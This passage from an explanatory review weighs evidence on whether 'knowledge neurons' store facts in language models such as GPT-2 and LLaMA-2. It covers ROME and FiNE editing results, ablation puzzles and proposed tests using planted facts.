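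Causal tracing for grammar did not show the distinct early feed-forward and late attention sites that Meng and colleagues had described. Many individual facts did not show this division either.

### How far an edited fact carries over

ROME is far more reliable than knowledge-neuron edits, so Niu and colleagues tested what else changes with the edited answer. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B gave the new answer to the edited prompt in 96% to 100% of cases. When the edit changed a person's field of work, for example from philosophy to linguistics, the models called the person a linguist in only 52% to 58% of cases. When it changed a country's capital, or the country that a city is capital of, the reverse statement changed in only 24% to 34% of cases.

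The second result is fairly weak evidence against storage, because a model could store the link from France to Paris and the link from Paris to France in separate weights, and editing one would then leave the other unchanged. A failure in the same direction is stronger evidence. After an edit changed GPT-2 XL's recommendation for a toothache to a lawyer, its recommendation for "tooth pain" was still a dentist, so the edit seems to have tied the new answer to particular words.

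Niu and colleagues think these failures support their view that the weights hold patterns of token expression, and they want researchers to study whole circuits, including attention. Unlike Hase and colleagues, they expect a better mechanistic understanding to lead to better control. *Knowledge Localization* keeps the idea of knowledge neurons but associates them with the query. It describes as a simplification the assumption that each fact has its own fixed neurons.

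However, poor carry-over is at least partly due to ROME itself. An edit in one layer that overrides a fact stored in another might easily miss some of the wordings that the original weights cover, which would make the edited fact more brittle than the original.

### The same neurons for nearly every fact

*Darkness Visible*, an April 2026 preprint by Peter Balogh, most strongly rejects the idea that these neurons store facts. It argues that knowledge neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small route information that attention has already retrieved. As part of its evidence, it reports that Dai and colleagues' method kept selecting the same neurons across 20 prompts, and that zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points.

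The probability rose on 17 prompts, by between 0.3 and 24.3 points, hardly changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one. On average, 7.3 of each prompt's top 20 neurons belonged to a group of 27 that Balogh had already identified from their general behavior, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. He acknowledges that chance is a weak baseline, since influential neurons would rank highly whatever they do.

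In his explanation, the top-ranked neurons promote function words such as "the" and "in", and removing them allows the model to give the factual answer. This fits Lv and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small tends to predict safe continuations rather than the correct capital. If so, these neurons are important to the prediction but don't store any of the 20 facts.

### How removing highly ranked neurons can help the answer

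When a program scales each neuron separately, integrated gradients gives the effect of ablating that neuron, so twenty positive scores would suggest that the neurons support the answer. The most ordinary reason they might not is that some of the scores were negative. *Darkness Visible* doesn't specify whether it ranked neurons by signed score or by absolute value. A neuron that strongly suppresses "Paris" has a large negative score, so ranking by absolute value would place it near the top. Removing it would then raise the probability of "Paris", as the score predicts, and we would learn about the ranking rule instead of the attribution method.

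A neuron could also have a positive attribution score even though removing it would raise the answer's score. This can happen if the program scaled the whole layer together, because each neuron's attribution score is then an average slope over states in which the other neurons are weaker than normal. Suppose the answer's score is $n_1(0.8 - n_2)$ and both activations are 1. As both neurons are scaled up from 0 to 1, the slope with respect to $n_1$ falls from 0.8 to −0.2, so its average is +0.3 and $n_1$ gets a positive attribution score. But removing $n_1$ from the intact model raises the answer's score from −0.2 to 0.

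Even correct scores for single neurons may not predict the effect of removing several. This can happen even in the last layer, which is followed only by the final normalization and the softmax, because the softmax alone is enough to cause it. Suppose "Paris", "the" and "a" would have equal logits without two particular neurons. One neuron adds 4 to "the" and subtracts 4 from "a", the other does the opposite, and each subtracts 0.1 from "Paris". Removing either neuron alone lowers the probability of "Paris", but removing both raises it.

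| Neurons set to zero | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.290 |
| Either one | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.333 |

Removing one neuron leaves the other unopposed, and a function word then takes almost all of the probability, so each neuron scores +0.27 when scaled alone. Removing both restores the balance and also removes their small effect against "Paris".

Reporting the signs of the 20 scores and zeroing the neurons one at a time would help considerably in showing which explanation is right. Whichever of the three is right, the rise is good evidence that these 20 neurons, taken together, were not supplying the answer.

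### How much one layer of a small model can show

The last layer of GPT-2 small, layer 11, is a poor place to look for stored facts. Lv and colleagues found that the capital overtakes the country's name one layer earlier, at layer 10. Choosing the top 20 neurons within layer 11 also always returns 20, even if the layer doesn't help recall the fact. Dai and colleagues' full procedure compares neurons across all layers and several wordings, and could return none from a given layer.

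Balogh also tested what layer 11 contains by decoding the output of its roughly 3,040 other neurons on 160 factual prompts, starting with the largest contributions. The right answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts, and on none of the 15 about capitals. But decoding a component's output in isolation can be misleading, as it was for the feed-forward block of layer 10.

*Darkness Visible* reports that the routing structure is specific to the last layer. Some neurons in that layer are active on almost exactly the same tokens, with an overlap of 0.998 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the highest overlap in any earlier layer is 0.384. This weakens the paper's suggestion that ROME changes routing instead of facts, because ROME normally edits much earlier layers. Balogh predicts that deeper models will have the same structure in their last layer but has not tested this.

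### Editing about twenty neurons

Recent results from editing neurons look much better. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used direct logit attribution to select the feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the logit of each token of the old answer at the last position. They excluded the last few layers because editing those made the model's text repetitive. They then trained a correction to each selected neuron's value vector. Their method, FiNE, changes about 20 neurons per fact, or roughly 97,000 weights in LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 45 million for ROME.

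They also made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen neurons, a control needed to support a claim about location. The table gives results for LLaMA-2 7B, in percent.

| | New answer | New answer when the prompt uses another name for the subject | Correct on related facts that should change too | Correct when reasoning from the new fact | Other facts about the subject unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
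| No edit | 27.0 | 27.8 | 26.1 | 26.2 | n/a |
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 25.8 | 35.1 | 49.1 |
| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 28.8 | 41.5 | 92.6 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 25.3 | 34.6 | 89.4 |

Editing random neurons produced the new answer almost as often as editing selected ones. The result was similar in LLaMA-3 8B, where both produced it 100% of the time, but in GPT-J editing random neurons did so only 85.6% of the time. A successful edit to a few neurons is therefore very weak evidence that those neurons held the old fact.

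FiNE is much better than ROME at leaving other facts about the subject unchanged. Pan and colleagues credit precise localization, but editing random neurons instead of the selected ones preserves nearly all of this advantage in LLaMA-2 and slightly increases it in GPT-J. Most of the improvement over ROME must therefore come from something else, perhaps from changing so few weights.

Selection did clearly help when the prompt used another name for the subject. It raised accuracy by 16 points in LLaMA-2, 11 in LLaMA-3 and 30 in GPT-J. The selected neurons write the old answer, so they are probably active whenever the model is about to give it, whichever name the prompt uses. That would make them good places to intercept the answer even if other weights retrieved it.

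The neurons' contents also suggest that they aren't specific to one fact. For the fact that Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, the top three neurons in LLaMA-2 all decode to words such as "Indian". None of those words refers to her, and the same neurons could contribute to the answer for any other Indian citizen. Editing them might change those answers too, but the benchmark could hardly detect this, because fewer than 1% of its prompts for checking unrelated facts name a different subject.

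Restricting the search to one layer also made little difference to how often edits succeeded. Pan and colleagues tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of LLaMA-2 separately, and the edits worked at least 99% of the time in each. This agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for whole layers. Accuracy with another name for the subject varied more, from 73.7% in layer 5 to 87.3% in layer 20.

The edit carries over only partly to the new fact's implications. On questions that require reasoning from the new fact, FiNE raised accuracy from 26.2% to 41.5%, but editing random neurons produced more than half of that gain. Accuracy on related facts that should also have changed was 28.8%, within the margin of error of the unedited model's 26.1%. By Niu and colleagues' standard, this edit doesn't fully replace a piece of knowledge either.

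### Evidence that would support a storage claim

A better test would remove a neuron and check which other answers get worse. If a neuron matters for "The capital of France is", its role should determine which related prompts it also affects.

| What the neuron responds to or promotes | "France's capital city is" | "The currency of France is" | "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" | "The capital of Italy is" |
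|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pairing of France with Paris | affected | unaffected | unaffected | unaffected |
| France | affected | affected | unaffected | unaffected |
| Paris | affected | unaffected | affected | unaffected |
| Questions about capitals | affected | unaffected | unaffected | affected |

Rewording the question can't distinguish these roles, since all four neurons pass that test. Most specificity tests include only some of the other columns. Pan and colleagues' test mainly covers other facts about the same subject, so it could reveal a neuron for France but not one for Paris.

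A fact could also be stored without any neuron matching the first row. Several neurons that each take part in many facts might produce "Paris" only in the combination that France activates. Their weights would then store the fact jointly, and someone looking for a dedicated neuron would wrongly conclude that the fact wasn't stored there. Removing the whole combination should still impair recall of this fact more than recall of others that share some of its neurons.

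The firmest way to test these methods is to plant new information in chosen neurons, because the researcher then knows where it is stored. Chang, Thomason and Jia did this with passages of text to compare localization methods, and the same approach would work for a made-up fact, such as a country's capital. If training changes only certain neurons in layer 17, those neurons must hold what the model newly learned. Researchers could then check whether each method ranks those neurons highly, and count the neurons that rank just as highly but only help to retrieve the fact.

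The same setup would test whether an edit at one layer can override a fact stored in another. After planting the made-up capital in layer 17, researchers would use ROME to change it at layer 6. If that worked as well as editing layer 17, a successful edit at a layer couldn't show where a fact was stored. However, a planted fact may be more compact than one the model learned from thousands of documents, so a method that finds planted facts could still miss learned ones.
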